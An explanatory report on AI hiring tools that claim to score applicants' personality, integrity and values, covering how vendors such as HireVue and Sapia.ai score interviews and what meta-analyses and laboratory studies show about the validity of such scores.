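# AI systems that claim to read the values and character of job applicants

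## What the tools do, and what it means for a score to be valid

Character screening means scoring job applicants on their personality, integrity or values rather than their skills or knowledge. Employers did this with questionnaires long before they had AI. Software companies now sell tools that score the same traits using recorded interviews, typed answers, short games, picture choices, photographs and social media posts. Employers use the scores to decide which applicants to look at first and which to turn away. Psychologists have standard ways of checking whether a test measures what its seller claims, and these apply to the new tools too.

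Suppose someone applies for a customer-service job at a company that uses HireVue, a large American seller of automated video interviews (AVIs). An AVI is a recorded interview, usually with no interviewer present, that software scores. HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* describes the process. A consent notice tells the applicant that AI will score the answers. If the applicant refuses AI scoring, a recruiter rates the recording on the same scale. A typical session has four to six interview questions and two or three games, and takes 15 to 25 minutes. Each interview question is meant to assess one "competency", such as adaptability, problem solving or willingness to learn. The applicant answers on camera and can re-record an answer if the employer allows it.

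A speech-to-text system then turns the recording into a transcript, with fewer than one word in ten wrong on average for English speakers in the United States. The company says that it scores only the words and ignores the face, the background and the tone of voice. It used to score faces too, but announced that it had stopped (Maurer, 2021, *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*). A language model converts the transcript into a list of 768 numbers that represent its meaning. A second model, which the company trained to imitate expert raters, turns those numbers into a rating on a five-step scale from "novice" to "expert". If the answer contains too little to score, the software flags it for a person.

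HireVue tests what earns a high rating by removing sentences from transcripts and measuring how much the score changes. In the adaptability model, phrases such as "handle change very easily" and "deal with challenges" strongly affect the score. The company takes this as evidence that the model follows its rating scale. A less generous reading is that both phrases are things people say about themselves, and can easily say even if they aren't true.

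In the last step, according to HireVue's help notes for recruiters, the software adds up the competency ratings and ranks the total against the employer's other applicants. A score of 75% means that the applicant scored higher than three quarters of them. The software also sorts applicants into a top, middle and bottom tier, and HireVue recommends reviewing the top tier first. The individual ratings use a worldwide comparison group, but the percentile uses only that employer's applicants, so the same answers could put a person in the top tier at one company and the middle tier at another. Some recruiters never see the numeric scores, because HireVue advises employers to hide them and display the tier labels.

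HireVue's *AI Readiness Guide*, which draws on the company's 2026 documents, describes the same scoring steps and adds a large language model (LLM), the kind of general text model behind chatbots. If the employer turns on the LLM, it summarises the interview and can explain the score in prose. The recruiter may then read one model's explanation of a score that a different model produced. The guide also stresses that employers set the thresholds and make the final decision.

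### Four kinds of input

**Recorded interviews.** Many of the qualities that HireVue scores fall between skill and character. Communication, for example, is mostly a skill, while dependability is close to a personality trait. Other vendors score personality explicitly. Qureos, a hiring platform in Dubai, launched a personality feature for its AI interviewer in January 2026. According to *Personality Analysis* (Zehra, 2026), written for the company, the recruiter picks traits from the Big Five (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability) and up to two questions for each. The AI interviewer asks the questions, follows up on short answers, and returns a score, a confidence level and a written summary for every trait. Qureos promises "a reliable read on behavioral fit".

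**Written and chat answers.** Sapia.ai, an Australian company, interviews applicants by text. Its *Candidate Explainer* tells them to expect five to seven questions, to write 50 to 150 words on each, and to be themselves. Software infers a personality profile from the wording. The company sends the profile to the applicant and says it does not share it with the employer. But in *Sapia Labs* it tells employers that it extracts language signals that "reliably predict job performance", and gives personality traits as its first example. *Explainable Personality Prediction Using Answers to Open-Ended Interview Questions* (Dai, Jayaratne and Jayatilleke, 2022), a paper by the company's researchers, uses the answers of more than 58,000 applicants who had also filled in a personality questionnaire.

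**Games and picture choices.** Traitify shows applicants a series of captioned images, and they answer "Me" or "Not Me" to each. According to Traitify's *Ethical Assessments*, this takes two to five minutes and yields a Big Five profile, which the software compares with a target profile for the job. Traitify says employers can "prioritize applicants who match top performers". Fortune (2025) described a FedEx applicant who took a personality test featuring a blue animated avatar, was told that they "tolerate mediocre work from others", and thought the five trait scores were inaccurate. Games are less direct, because software infers traits from how the applicant plays. Harver's *Connecting Values to Applicants* makes the strongest claim, that behavioural games give employers "instant visibility into values alignment".

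**Social media and photographs.** These tools may require nothing from the applicant except consent. Ferretly advertises "OCEAN personality assessments" drawn from public online activity. OCEAN stands for the Big Five traits, with neuroticism in place of its opposite, emotional stability. Ferretly's *AI-Powered Social Media Screening Software* promises to "reveal character beyond the resume" in under five minutes, starting at $29 a person. Humantic AI has offered a Big Five profile from just a LinkedIn or email address.

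Tools that score photographs need even less material. Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, used AI to derive Big Five scores from the faces of 96,000 MBA graduates, and warned that industry screening increasingly uses the technique. According to an interview in Knowledge at Wharton, the graduates took no personality test, so their scores can't be compared with questionnaire results. The researchers checked the model on other groups of people.

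### Traits, integrity and values

Vendors use "personality", "character", "integrity", "values" and "fit" loosely. The words refer to different things, and each needs different evidence.

A trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel and act in a certain way. Conscientious people are organised and persistent, extraverts are sociable and assertive, agreeable people cooperate readily, emotionally stable people stay calm, and open people like new ideas. The usual way to measure traits is to ask people about themselves. Hogan Assessments, a test publisher, gave Fortune (2025) sample statements for applicants to agree or disagree with, including "Deadlines don't bother me" and "I ask other people a lot of questions". A questionnaire combines many answers because a single answer is weak evidence of a trait.

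Sapia.ai uses HEXACO, a six-trait model that adds honesty-humility to traits resembling the Big Five. *Candidate Explainer* lists the parts of honesty-humility as sincerity, fairness, greed avoidance and modesty. This trait comes closer than any other in the two models to what most people mean by good character. *Candidate Explainer* also tells applicants that there is no right or wrong personality score. That describes a trait model fairly, but it fits awkwardly with hiring, where some profiles do better than others.

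When employers talk about integrity, they mostly mean how someone is likely to behave at work. An integrity test is a questionnaire meant to predict theft, absence, rule-breaking and other behaviour that harms the employer or colleagues, which psychologists call counterproductive work behaviour. Vendors of social media screening often make a similar claim without using the word "integrity". Fama's *Our Product* advertises a search of more than 10,000 public sources for eight kinds of workplace misconduct. A report like that may be quite accurate about what someone posted, but that doesn't show that the post predicts how they will behave at work.

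Values are what a person thinks worth pursuing. Two equally conscientious people can have completely different values, one wanting security and the other independence. A "fit" score compares the applicant's values with the employer's, so it can change when the employer rewrites its values statement, even if the applicant hasn't changed. It also needs an accurate account of both sets of values, and a company's published values may be a poor guide to how people there behave. Harver describes mapping applicants' behaviour in its games onto one client's "Head, Heart, Hands" ethos and tailoring the language of its reports to each customer. Renaming a result in the client's vocabulary adds no information about the applicant. To show that the games measure "heart", someone would have to define it and compare the scores with other evidence of it. Assessing integrity and values also raises a dispute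 about what trustworthiness is and who gets to define it.

### Reliability and three kinds of validity

Most of the evidence on these tools consists of correlations. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, and it equals their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. If each pair of numbers is plotted as a point, an r of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 means they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

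Reliability is how far a measure gives the same person the same score when nothing relevant has changed. The most direct check is to test people twice, some weeks apart, and correlate the scores. Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, knew of no evidence before their own study that AVI scores were reliable. They also gave reasons to expect low reliability: people improve with practice, their mood and nerves vary, and they may talk about different events the second time.

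Vendors sometimes offer consistency instead. HireVue calls its models "completely consistent" because every answer goes through the same algorithm and criteria. This removes one source of error, interviewers who are harsher at some times of day than at others. But it only means that the same transcript gets the same score. An applicant who tells a different story on another day produces a different transcript, and the same algorithm can give that person a very different score.

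Convergent validity is agreement between a score and other measures of the same trait, such as the applicant's own questionnaire answers or an observer rating. An observer rating is a personality rating by someone else, such as a trained person who watches the interview. Both kinds of measure can be wrong. Hickman and colleagues point out that people have access to their own thoughts and feelings but tend to flatter themselves, while observers see behaviour from outside and can misread it. HireVue's reported average r of .69 with expert raters, across 99,411 rated answers, is a measure of convergent validity. It shows that the software reproduces trained raters' judgements fairly well, but if those raters were wrong about someone, the software will probably be wrong in the same way.

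A score has discriminant validity if it does not agree strongly with measures of different traits. If a tool's scores for conscientiousness, openness and emotional stability always rise and fall together, the tool has probably measured one general impression, perhaps how fluently people talk, and reported it under three names. It could still show good convergent validity, since human raters like fluent talkers too. Researchers therefore report the two kinds of validity together.

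Criterion validity is the correlation between a score and an outcome that matters, such as job performance, theft or how long people stay. Employers are paying for this kind of validity, and a tool can have the other kinds without it. For example, a tool might measure extraversion very well and be useless for hiring night-shift warehouse staff. Studies of AVIs often don't test criterion validity. SIOP, the American society for industrial and organisational psychologists, lists the lack of any job outcome as a limitation in its summary of the Hickman study.

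### The limit that unreliability sets

An unreliable score cannot predict well, and one can say exactly how badly it is held back. Treat each score as a person's true standing plus random error. Random errors are unrelated to everything else, so they widen the spread of the scores without adding to what two sets of scores have in common. The correlation shrinks accordingly:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome)

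A true correlation cannot be larger than 1, so the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If a personality score has a reliability of .50 and supervisors' performance ratings have a reliability of .60, the observed correlation cannot exceed √.30, or about .55, even if the trait completely determined performance. If the true correlation were .44, the observed correlation would be about .24.

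Researchers often run this calculation backwards and publish a "corrected" correlation, which is larger than the one they observed. Correcting for error in the outcome is reasonable, because employers care about actual performance and supervisors' ratings are a rough measure of it. Correcting for error in the test is less useful to employers, because they have to hire using scores that contain that error.

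The ceiling assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If a confident manner that has nothing to do with the work raises both an interview score and a supervisor's rating, the shared error inflates r and makes the tool look better than it is.

### What a correlation means in hires

Suppose that half of all applicants would make good workers, and that the employer hires the top-scoring half. If scores and performance both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the chance that an applicant is above the midpoint on both is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π, with the angle in radians. Dividing by the half who get hired gives the share of good workers among them:

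share of good hires = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For r = .24 this comes to about 58%. With 200 applicants and 100 jobs, choosing at random would produce 50 good hires on average, and choosing by score would produce about 58. The other 42 hires would be poor, and 42 of the rejected applicants would have done well.

| Correlation with performance (r) | Good hires per 100, if half are good and half get hired |
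|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| .10 | 53 |
| .24 | 58 |
| .40 | 63 |
| .50 | 67 |
| 1 | 100 |

Eight extra good hires in every hundred could be worth a lot to a company that recruits thousands of people a year. For an individual applicant, the same r of .24 looks much weaker, because someone in the rejected half still had a 42% chance of being good at the job. The share of good hires also depends on how selective the employer can be. With the same r, an employer that took only the top-scoring tenth would get about 67% good hires, but it would also turn away far more people who could have done the work.

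The formula requires a correlation with performance, but HireVue's .69 is a correlation with expert ratings. Putting it into the formula gives 74%, which would be the share of the model's top-half answers that expert raters would also place in their top half. It doesn't measure how many of those people turn out to be good employees.

### How widely employers use them

There is no good figure for how common AI character screening is. The soundest recent survey of AI in hiring is *The State of AI in HR 2026*, for which the Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM) questioned 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025. It found that 39% used AI somewhere in their HR work and 27% used it in recruiting. Much of that use was routine, such as reading CVs and scheduling interviews, so the share that scores personality is presumably much smaller.

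Polls by companies that sell CV-writing tools give much higher numbers. In MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, based on a March 2026 poll of 1,000 American HR staff, 73% said they used AI in hiring decisions. In August 2025, Resume.org polled 1,399 American workers who knew their company's hiring practices, and 57% said the company used AI to support hiring, according to HR Tech Feed's *Survey*. Of those companies, 66% used it for candidate assessments and 34% for interviews, so about one in five of all the companies used it for interviews. HR Dive added that some of these employers analyse applicants' language and tone or collect facial recognition data. But "candidate assessments" can include typing or maths tests, and the figures do not separate these from personality assessments.

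British graduate recruiters seem more cautious. The Institute of Student Employers (ISE) found that people still run 94% to 100% of in-person interviews, group tasks and similar exercises without automation. AI-only systems were more common in game-based assessments, at 15%.

The remaining counts come from the vendors themselves. HireVue reports more than 40 million video interviews and over 200 million assessments for some 1,100 customers, but not how many of these scored personality. Such totals deserve some caution. The 2025 statement reports that 80% of applicants enjoyed the experience and 89% felt it respected their time, based on feedback from 1.5 million people. HireVue's later guide gives the same percentages but attributes them to feedback from more than 174 million.

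## Pooled studies of personality and integrity questionnaires

Most of the traits that AI character screening measures come from older questionnaires, as does the training data in some cases, such as Sapia.ai's. Software that learns to reproduce questionnaire scores will usually predict how someone works no better than the questionnaire does, unless it picks up something useful that the questionnaire misses. Psychologists have decades of evidence on how well the questionnaires predict, but their best-known estimates for integrity tests differ by a factor of nearly three.

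### Two designs of integrity test

An overt integrity test asks directly about dishonesty. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990), a report for the US Congress, gives examples that ask applicants how honest they are and whether taking small things home from work counts as stealing. Some overt tests also ask applicants what they have stolen.

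A personality-based test conceals its purpose. Its items might include the questions "how often do you blush?" and "do you make your bed?", or the true-or-false statement "you love to take chances". The publisher combines the answers into scores for traits such as dependability, and uses these to predict absence, drug use, violence and rule-breaking as well as theft.

Both types of integrity test existed long before 1988, but sales grew after Congress stopped most private employers from giving applicants lie-detector tests that year. By 1990, according to FindLaw, an estimated 6,000 organisations were giving as many as five million integrity tests a year. Employers mainly used them for jobs such as shop assistant. Critics complained that employers usually received only a verdict, such as "recommend" or "not acceptable".

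### Where the figure of .41 comes from

A meta-analysis pools correlations from many studies, usually giving larger samples more weight, so that chance results in small studies tend to cancel out. For *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (1992), Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt contacted the publishers of the 43 integrity tests that an earlier review had found in use in the United States, and of others the review had missed. They gathered 665 correlations covering 576,464 data points. A journal published the work in 1993 as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*. None of the three researchers had ties to a test publisher.

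Their best-known result is a correlation of .41 between integrity scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance. It rests on a small part of the collection, 23 correlations covering 6,674 people, but these came from predictive studies, the design closest to real hiring. Applicants took the test, and supervisors rated them later, once they were in the job. In a concurrent study, researchers test current employees and measure their performance at about the same time.

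The average correlation in those 23 results was .25, and two corrections raised it to .41. The first was for unreliable ratings by supervisors. Ones and colleagues put the reliability of those ratings at .52, and dividing .25 by √.52 gives about .35.

The second was for range restriction. Researchers can only measure the job performance of people who got the job. If the employer turned away the low scorers, the scores of those who remain lie closer together, and the correlation among them is weaker than it would be among all applicants. The standard correction is

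corrected r = Ur / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

where U is the spread (standard deviation) of applicants' scores divided by the spread among the people studied. Ones and colleagues found that the people studied had, on average, 81% of the applicants' spread, so U is 1/.81, or 1.23. Putting r = .35 into the formula gives about .42. The slightly different published figure comes from a more elaborate version of the same calculation.

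A test with a correlation of .41 would be very useful. If half the applicants are good and half are hired, the earlier formula gives about 63 good hires in every hundred, compared with 50 from hiring at random.

For counterproductive work behaviour the average corrected correlation was higher still, at .47, but the individual results varied widely. Sampling error and the other statistical flaws that the researchers could correct for explained only 9% of the variation. When applicants took overt tests, their scores had a correlation of .39 with later misconduct of all kinds, as recorded by someone other than the applicant, and .13 with theft alone. The corrected correlation was much higher, at .99, when existing employees took an overt test and admitted to misconduct at about the same time, which taken literally would mean that the test and the admissions measured almost the same thing.

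### The 2012 dispute over publishers' data

Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, pooled the research again under stricter inclusion rules, accepting only studies that met professional standards for validating a test and that tried to predict the behaviour of individual workers. This left 104 studies, about half of them by test publishers. The correlation with job performance was .12 before correction and .15 after it, or about 55 good hires in a hundred.

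| Outcome | Ones and colleagues, corrected | Van Iddekinge and colleagues, observed | Van Iddekinge and colleagues, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .34 (.41 in predictive studies of applicants) | .12 | .15 |
| Performance in training | – | .13 | .16 |
| Leaving the job | – | .07 | .09 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, all measures | .47 | .26 | .32 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, admitted by the worker | .58 | – | .42 |
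| Counterproductive behaviour, from other sources | .32 | – | .15 (records), .11 (other people's reports) |

The corrected columns are not quite comparable, because Ones and colleagues corrected for range restriction and Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2012) did not in their main figures. This makes little difference, since the correction raised the 2012 estimate for job performance only from .15 to .18.

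The result that caused the most trouble was that the corrected correlation with job performance was .27 in studies by test publishers but .12 in all other studies.

As early as 1990, the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that investigators working for the test publishers did most of the research. A company that runs ten studies and releases the best five will inflate the average without falsifying any data. Ones and colleagues looked for a related bias by comparing the published and unpublished results in their own collection, and found practically no difference. That doesn't rule out selective release by test publishers, because their staff can publish in journals too.

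The same issue of the *Journal of Applied Psychology* carried two replies. Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012), writing on behalf of the industry in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, welcomed the finding that the tests predict counterproductive behaviour, but alleged coding errors and objected to the implication that publishers produce biased research. They also complained that the analysis left out whole types of evidence, such as studies of a company's losses before and after it adopted a test. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012), in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, argued that the new analysis covered only part of the evidence and counted some scales that were not integrity tests. They added that the gap between publishers' results and others' could have innocent causes, such as publishers having access to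 employers who keep better records.

Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency*, replied that they had checked the older studies they could obtain, and that only about 30% met their inclusion criteria. Some of the rejected studies used lie-detector results as the outcome, with corrected correlations as high as .80. Agreement with a lie detector is poor evidence that a test predicts theft, because the lie detector may be wrong.

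In *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, Sackett and Schmitt (2012) thought it unlikely that the entry rules explained the whole difference. They compared the two analyses on only the most relevant studies, those that tested applicants first and later measured their behaviour without relying on self-reports. None of the exclusions, the corrections or chance differences in which studies existed seemed likely to account for the disagreement. Outsiders could not trace the cause because neither team had documented every figure it used.

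For now, the lower estimate is safer for employers to plan on, because it is closer to what researchers with no test to sell have found. Test publishers still do some of the research. *Los predictores de personalidad normales y perjudiciales de los comportamientos laborales contraproductivos* (Boudreaux, Muller and colleagues, 2026) tested Hogan Assessments' own scales against 11 kinds of counterproductive behaviour, and three of the four researchers work for Hogan. The study found that the scales for "derailing" tendencies were the strongest predictors of overt misconduct.

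### Why admitted theft is a weak outcome measure

In both meta-analyses, integrity tests appear to predict misconduct much better when it is measured by what workers admit to. The simplest explanation is that the same person supplies both the test answers and the admission. Someone who is willing to tell an employer "I have taken things home" will probably also answer questions about attitudes to theft frankly. Someone who is careful about appearances, as applicants have an obvious reason to be, will give clean answers to both. The two sets of answers will then agree, whether or not either is true. This shared error inflates the correlation, and correcting for unreliability inflates it further.

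Every study of admissions in Ones and colleagues' detailed breakdown was concurrent, so none showed that a score predicted anything that happened later.

The Office of Technology Assessment raised two further problems with using admissions of theft to measure dishonesty. Admitting a theft is itself honest, so the measure partly counts honesty as dishonesty. And if researchers trust applicants to admit their thefts, an employer could ask applicants what they have stolen instead of giving them a test.

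The alternative is to count only the thefts that employers detect, but employers miss many. Ones and colleagues therefore argued that records are not clearly the better measure. They cited research on juvenile delinquents in which admissions correlated about .50 with actual behaviour. They also checked whether poor detection could explain the weak result for theft. They calculated that even if records of theft had a reliability of only .30, the corrected correlation would rise from .13 to just .20. This suggests that poor records probably obscure some of the tests' value, but not most of it.

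### A revised correction, and the Big Five

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain the revision they had published the year before to the way meta-analyses correct for range restriction. Calculating the correction requires knowing how widely applicants' scores varied, and this information comes almost entirely from predictive studies. Meta-analysts had applied the average correction from those studies to every study, but about 80% of the studies were concurrent. Their subjects were existing staff hired on some other basis, so the scores had usually lost little of their spread and needed little correction.

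The team therefore recalculated the validity of many hiring methods, leaving out the correction where they had no sound basis for it. The estimate fell from .41 to .31 for integrity tests and from .31 to .21 for conscientiousness questionnaires.

| Method | Average corrected correlation with job performance | Value exceeded in about 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .42 | .18 |
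| Integrity test | .31 | .05 |
| Conscientiousness, with questions about behaviour at work | .25 | .25 |
| Conscientiousness, general questions | .21 | .02 |
| Unstructured interview | .19 | −.01 |
| Extraversion, general questions | .11 | −.06 |
| Agreeableness, general questions | .10 | −.08 |
| Emotional stability, general questions | .09 | −.01 |
| Openness, general questions | .06 | −.03 |

The spread in the last column matters as much as the average. Integrity tests have one of the widest spreads of any method in the review, so an employer who buys one expecting .31 could easily get .10 or .50. Results for conscientiousness vary much less when the questions ask how people behave at work, which is an easy improvement to make.

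Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, disputed the new approach and described conditions in which range restriction matters in concurrent studies. Sackett and colleagues accept that such conditions exist but think they are rare, because the original hiring method would have to correlate above .70 with the test under study and the employer would have to have hired no more than about one applicant in ten. Ones and Viswesvaran, two of the three researchers behind the .41 figure, also objected. In *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems*, Sackett and colleagues maintained that a correction calculated from applicant data is not automatically appropriate for studies of existing staff.

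This argument has a limited effect on the figures for integrity tests. The estimate of .41 came from predictive studies, where the correction is easier to defend, and it would still be .35 without the correction. Something else must explain the difference between .35 and .15.

The bottom half of the table shows that four of the Big Five traits barely predict overall performance even when a questionnaire measures them, so most of a full Big Five profile from software is little help in predicting it. (These traits may matter more in particular jobs, such as extraversion in sales.) Conscientiousness predicts performance better, but software that only approximates the questionnaire score loses some of that predictive value. Suppose an AI tool's conscientiousness score correlates .50 with the questionnaire score, and the tool picks up nothing else that bears on the job. Its correlation with performance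 would then be about .50 × .21, or .11. That would give 53 good hires in a hundred, compared with 50 from picking at random.

### Conscientiousness and integrity

Ones and colleagues suspected that integrity tests mostly measure conscientiousness. Publishers claimed their tests measured responsibility, work ethic, moral reasoning, hostility and much else, but the questions looked similar, and many were about being careless or breaking rules. Overt tests also predicted general misconduct better than they predicted theft, which was evidence against a distinct trait of "theft-proneness".

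The later figures don't fit neatly with the idea that integrity is just conscientiousness. If it were, the two kinds of test should predict about equally well, but Sackett and colleagues' averages are .31 for integrity and .21 for conscientiousness. They also put both into one equation with cognitive ability, structured interviews, questions about life history and tests of judgement in work situations. Integrity received a weight of .28 and conscientiousness −.04, so a conscientiousness score added almost nothing for an employer who already had all the others.

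Integrity tests therefore seem to measure something more, and psychologists disagree about what it is. *Mapping Integrity in the Domain of Trait Personality* (Laginess, 2017) lists four candidates: conscientiousness, the honesty-humility trait from HEXACO, a blend of several broad traits, or a blend of narrower ones. The validity figures for integrity tests don't apply to an AI tool that copies a conscientiousness questionnaire, even if the vendor describes both as measures of character.

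### False positives

A correlation describes a whole group of applicants, so a test can correlate with a behaviour and still be wrong about many of the people it flags, particularly when the behaviour is rare.

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, 50 would steal from the employer. A test flags 80% of those 50 and 20% of the other 950.

| | Would steal | Would not steal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
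| Flagged | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Passed | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The test flags 230 people, of whom only 40 (17%) would steal and 190 are false positives. The false positives outnumber the thieves because there are 19 times as many honest applicants as dishonest ones, so a fifth of the honest group is more people than four fifths of the dishonest group. The employer still gains a good deal, since 5% of all applicants would steal but only 1.3% of those who pass would.

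This imaginary test is also fairly good. In the table, being flagged correlates with stealing at .31, well above the .13 that Ones and colleagues estimated between real tests and detected theft.

The Office of Technology Assessment found five studies in which employers hired people regardless of their test scores and later recorded who was caught stealing, or something close to it. The publishers of the tests ran all five studies.

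| People tested | Failed the test | Failed and caught | Passed and caught | Share of those failing who were not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 479 | 238 | 16 | 1 | 93% |
| 3,790 | 2,220 | 75 | 16 | 97% |
| 527 | 354 | 28 | 5 | 92% |
| 61 | 11 | 3 | 3 | 73% |
| 801 | 329 | 11 | 10 | 97% |

Across the five studies combined, employers caught 4.2% of the people who failed the tests and 1.4% of those who passed. The tests carried some information, since people who failed were three times as likely to be caught, but more than 95% of those who failed were never caught.

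Some of the people who failed but were not caught stealing were presumably thieves too. If employers caught only one thief in ten, the 75 people caught among the 2,220 who failed in the largest study would imply 750 thieves, and about two thirds of those who failed would still be honest.

The office concluded that the research was too weak to support the claim that the tests reliably predict dishonest behaviour at work, but it did not declare them useless. Jones, Arnold and Harris (1991), in *Integrity Testing*, called the report scientifically flawed and potentially misleading to businesses and state legislatures. Jones and Harris worked for test publishers, and both later signed the industry's 2012 reply.

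Ones and colleagues objected, more convincingly, that counting false positives assumes the employer would otherwise hire everybody. Usually there are more applicants than jobs, so some honest people get turned away whatever the employer does. If the employer in the example had exactly 770 jobs and filled them by lottery, it would turn away about 218 honest people and hire about 38 future thieves, compared with 190 and 10 using the test. When the number of jobs is fixed, a test with any validity makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than chance.

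The arithmetic is right, and it is a good reason not to reject a test merely because most of the people it flags are honest. But employers rarely choose by lottery, so the fair comparison is with whatever else they would have used, and a structured interview predicts job performance better than the test on average. The argument also leaves out the stigma of failing a test, which losing a lottery doesn't carry. An employer who sees "high risk of theft" beside a name will probably believe it, and in the example would be wrong five times out of six.

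The Office of Technology Assessment also worried that the same honest people could be turned down for one job after another. Interviewers make plenty of mistakes, but different interviewers make different ones, so an honest person whom one of them distrusts has a fair chance with the next. A reliable test gives that person much the same score every time, so if many employers use the same test, or tests that closely agree, they can all reject the same person.

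## Laboratory studies of personality scores from interviews

Interview software has to infer traits from how people talk about other things, such as a difficult project, which is harder than scoring a questionnaire. Most tests of this software use volunteers in mock interviews, since researchers can then collect questionnaires and observer ratings for the same people. In these studies, the software's scores match observers' ratings fairly well for some traits, especially extraversion, but they usually match people's ratings of themselves much less closely.

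### How software learns to score an interview

Hickman and colleagues described their system in detail, so it is a good guide to how such tools work. They ran each recording through IBM's speech-to-text software, then used other programs to turn the interview into a long list of numbers.

Some of the numbers describe the words: how many there were, what share had more than six letters, how many fell into categories such as anxiety or agreement, and how often the person used particular words and two-word phrases. Others describe the voice, including its pitch, loudness, speed and hoarseness. The rest describe the face and head, including the strength of 19 facial movements and which tended to occur together.

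A model can turn these numbers into a personality score only after learning from examples that researchers supply. Hickman and colleagues tried both self-reports and observer ratings as examples. For the self-reports, participants filled in a Big Five questionnaire of 50 or 60 items. For the observer ratings, at least three people with an hour or two of training watched each interview and rated the participant on a ten-item form.

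The model itself is a weighted sum. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give a predicted trait score. The software looks for the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

½ × (average squared error) + λ × [α × Σ|b| + ½(1 − α) × Σb²]

The error is the gap between the predicted score and the questionnaire or observer score, and b stands for each weight in turn. The second half of the formula penalises large weights, so a word keeps its weight only if it reduces the error enough. Without this penalty, the model would fit coincidences. If the three most outgoing people in the sample happened to mention dogs, "dog" would get a large weight. λ sets the size of the penalty, and α sets how far it removes weak predictors rather than shrinking their weights.

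Testing a model on the people it was trained on would make it look better than it is, so the researchers split each sample into ten parts. They trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing. As a harder test, they applied the finished models to different people who had answered different questions.

An LLM can be prompted to score personality without examples of how raters judged similar applicants. The user pastes in a transcript, names the traits and asks for a score, usually from 1 to 5. The score depends on whatever links between language and personality the LLM picked up from general text. Because it needs no rated examples, the method is cheap enough for any recruiter to try. HireVue's two-model system falls somewhere between prompting and methods that learn from raters' judgments.

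### Three samples of mock interviews

The main study by Hickman and colleagues covered 1,073 people. Of these, 324 were online workers paid a dollar or two to talk for about three minutes about a personal topic or their dream job. Another 432 were students who introduced themselves and described times when they had shown leadership and worked in a team. The other 317 were students who answered five questions, each written to bring out one of the Big Five traits. A separate group of 99 students did the same interview twice, 16 days apart on average.

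The table gives average correlations across the models from the three samples.

| Trait | Trained on self-reports: agreement with self-reports | Trained on observers: agreement with observers | Trained on observers: agreement on new people and questions | Trained on observers: stability between two interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .13 | .65 | .64 | .70 |
| Agreeableness | .11 | .34 | .26 | .43 |
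| Conscientiousness | .01 | .42 | .44 | .65 |
| Emotional stability | .21 | .27 | .21 | .23 |
| Openness | .06 | .35 | .29 | .52 |

Models trained on self-reports performed very poorly. Their scores for conscientiousness, the Big Five trait that best predicts job performance, had almost no relationship with people's own answers. When the researchers tested these models on new people and questions, the average correlation was no higher than .10 for any trait.

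Models trained on observers' ratings did much better. The researchers' benchmark was .46, roughly how well two individual raters agreed in the sample of online workers. The models' scores for extraversion clearly passed it, and those for conscientiousness came close. The benchmark is a little generous to the software, because the researchers compared it with the average of several raters, which is easier to agree with than one person's rating.

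These scores also worked nearly as well on new people and questions, with the average correlation falling only from .40 to .37. That is encouraging for vendors that let employers write their own questions. But two of the three samples were students at the same university, and none of the participants were competing for a job.

The scores were less stable than those from questionnaires. Hickman and colleagues cite a study in which people's Big Five questionnaire scores correlated between .63 and .83 over six years. Only two of the software's five scores reached .63 over about two weeks. Stability alone also doesn't show that a score measures the intended trait. Scores from the models trained on self-reports of emotional stability were fairly stable, correlating .76 between the two interviews, but they correlated only .10 with new people's questionnaire answers. The models measured something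 consistent about how people talk, but not emotional stability as those people described it.

The researchers also tested whether scores depended on the sample used to train the model. They scored students' first interview with one model and their second with a model trained on a different sample. The two scores correlated .66 for extraversion, .53 for conscientiousness, .31 for openness, .19 for agreeableness and .05 for emotional stability. Two vendors could therefore follow the same published method, both report "emotional stability", and rank the same applicants in almost unrelated orders.

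Discriminant validity was mixed. When the models from the five-question interviews scored people in the other two samples, their openness scores correlated .42 and .46 with raters' judgements of extraversion, but only .23 and .30 with raters' judgements of openness. An employer using these models would in effect have received a second extraversion score labelled as openness.

### Other trained systems

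An earlier study, *Validity Evidence for Off-the-Shelf Language-Based Personality Assessment Using Video Interviews* (Hickman, Tay and Woo, 2019), tested IBM Watson Personality Insights, a commercial product that inferred traits from text, on interview transcripts. It found weak agreement for openness and agreeableness and no evidence of validity for extraversion or conscientiousness. The neuroticism scores correlated with people's ratings in the wrong direction. The product's algorithm was developed from Twitter posts, and people don't talk in interviews the way they write on Twitter.

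In *Beyond traditional interviews*, Koutsoumpis, Ghassemi and colleagues (2024) trained models on the words, faces and voices of 710 people who answered eight questions about extraversion and conscientiousness. The scores were somewhat stable over seven months, but less stable than the usual standards for hiring tests require.

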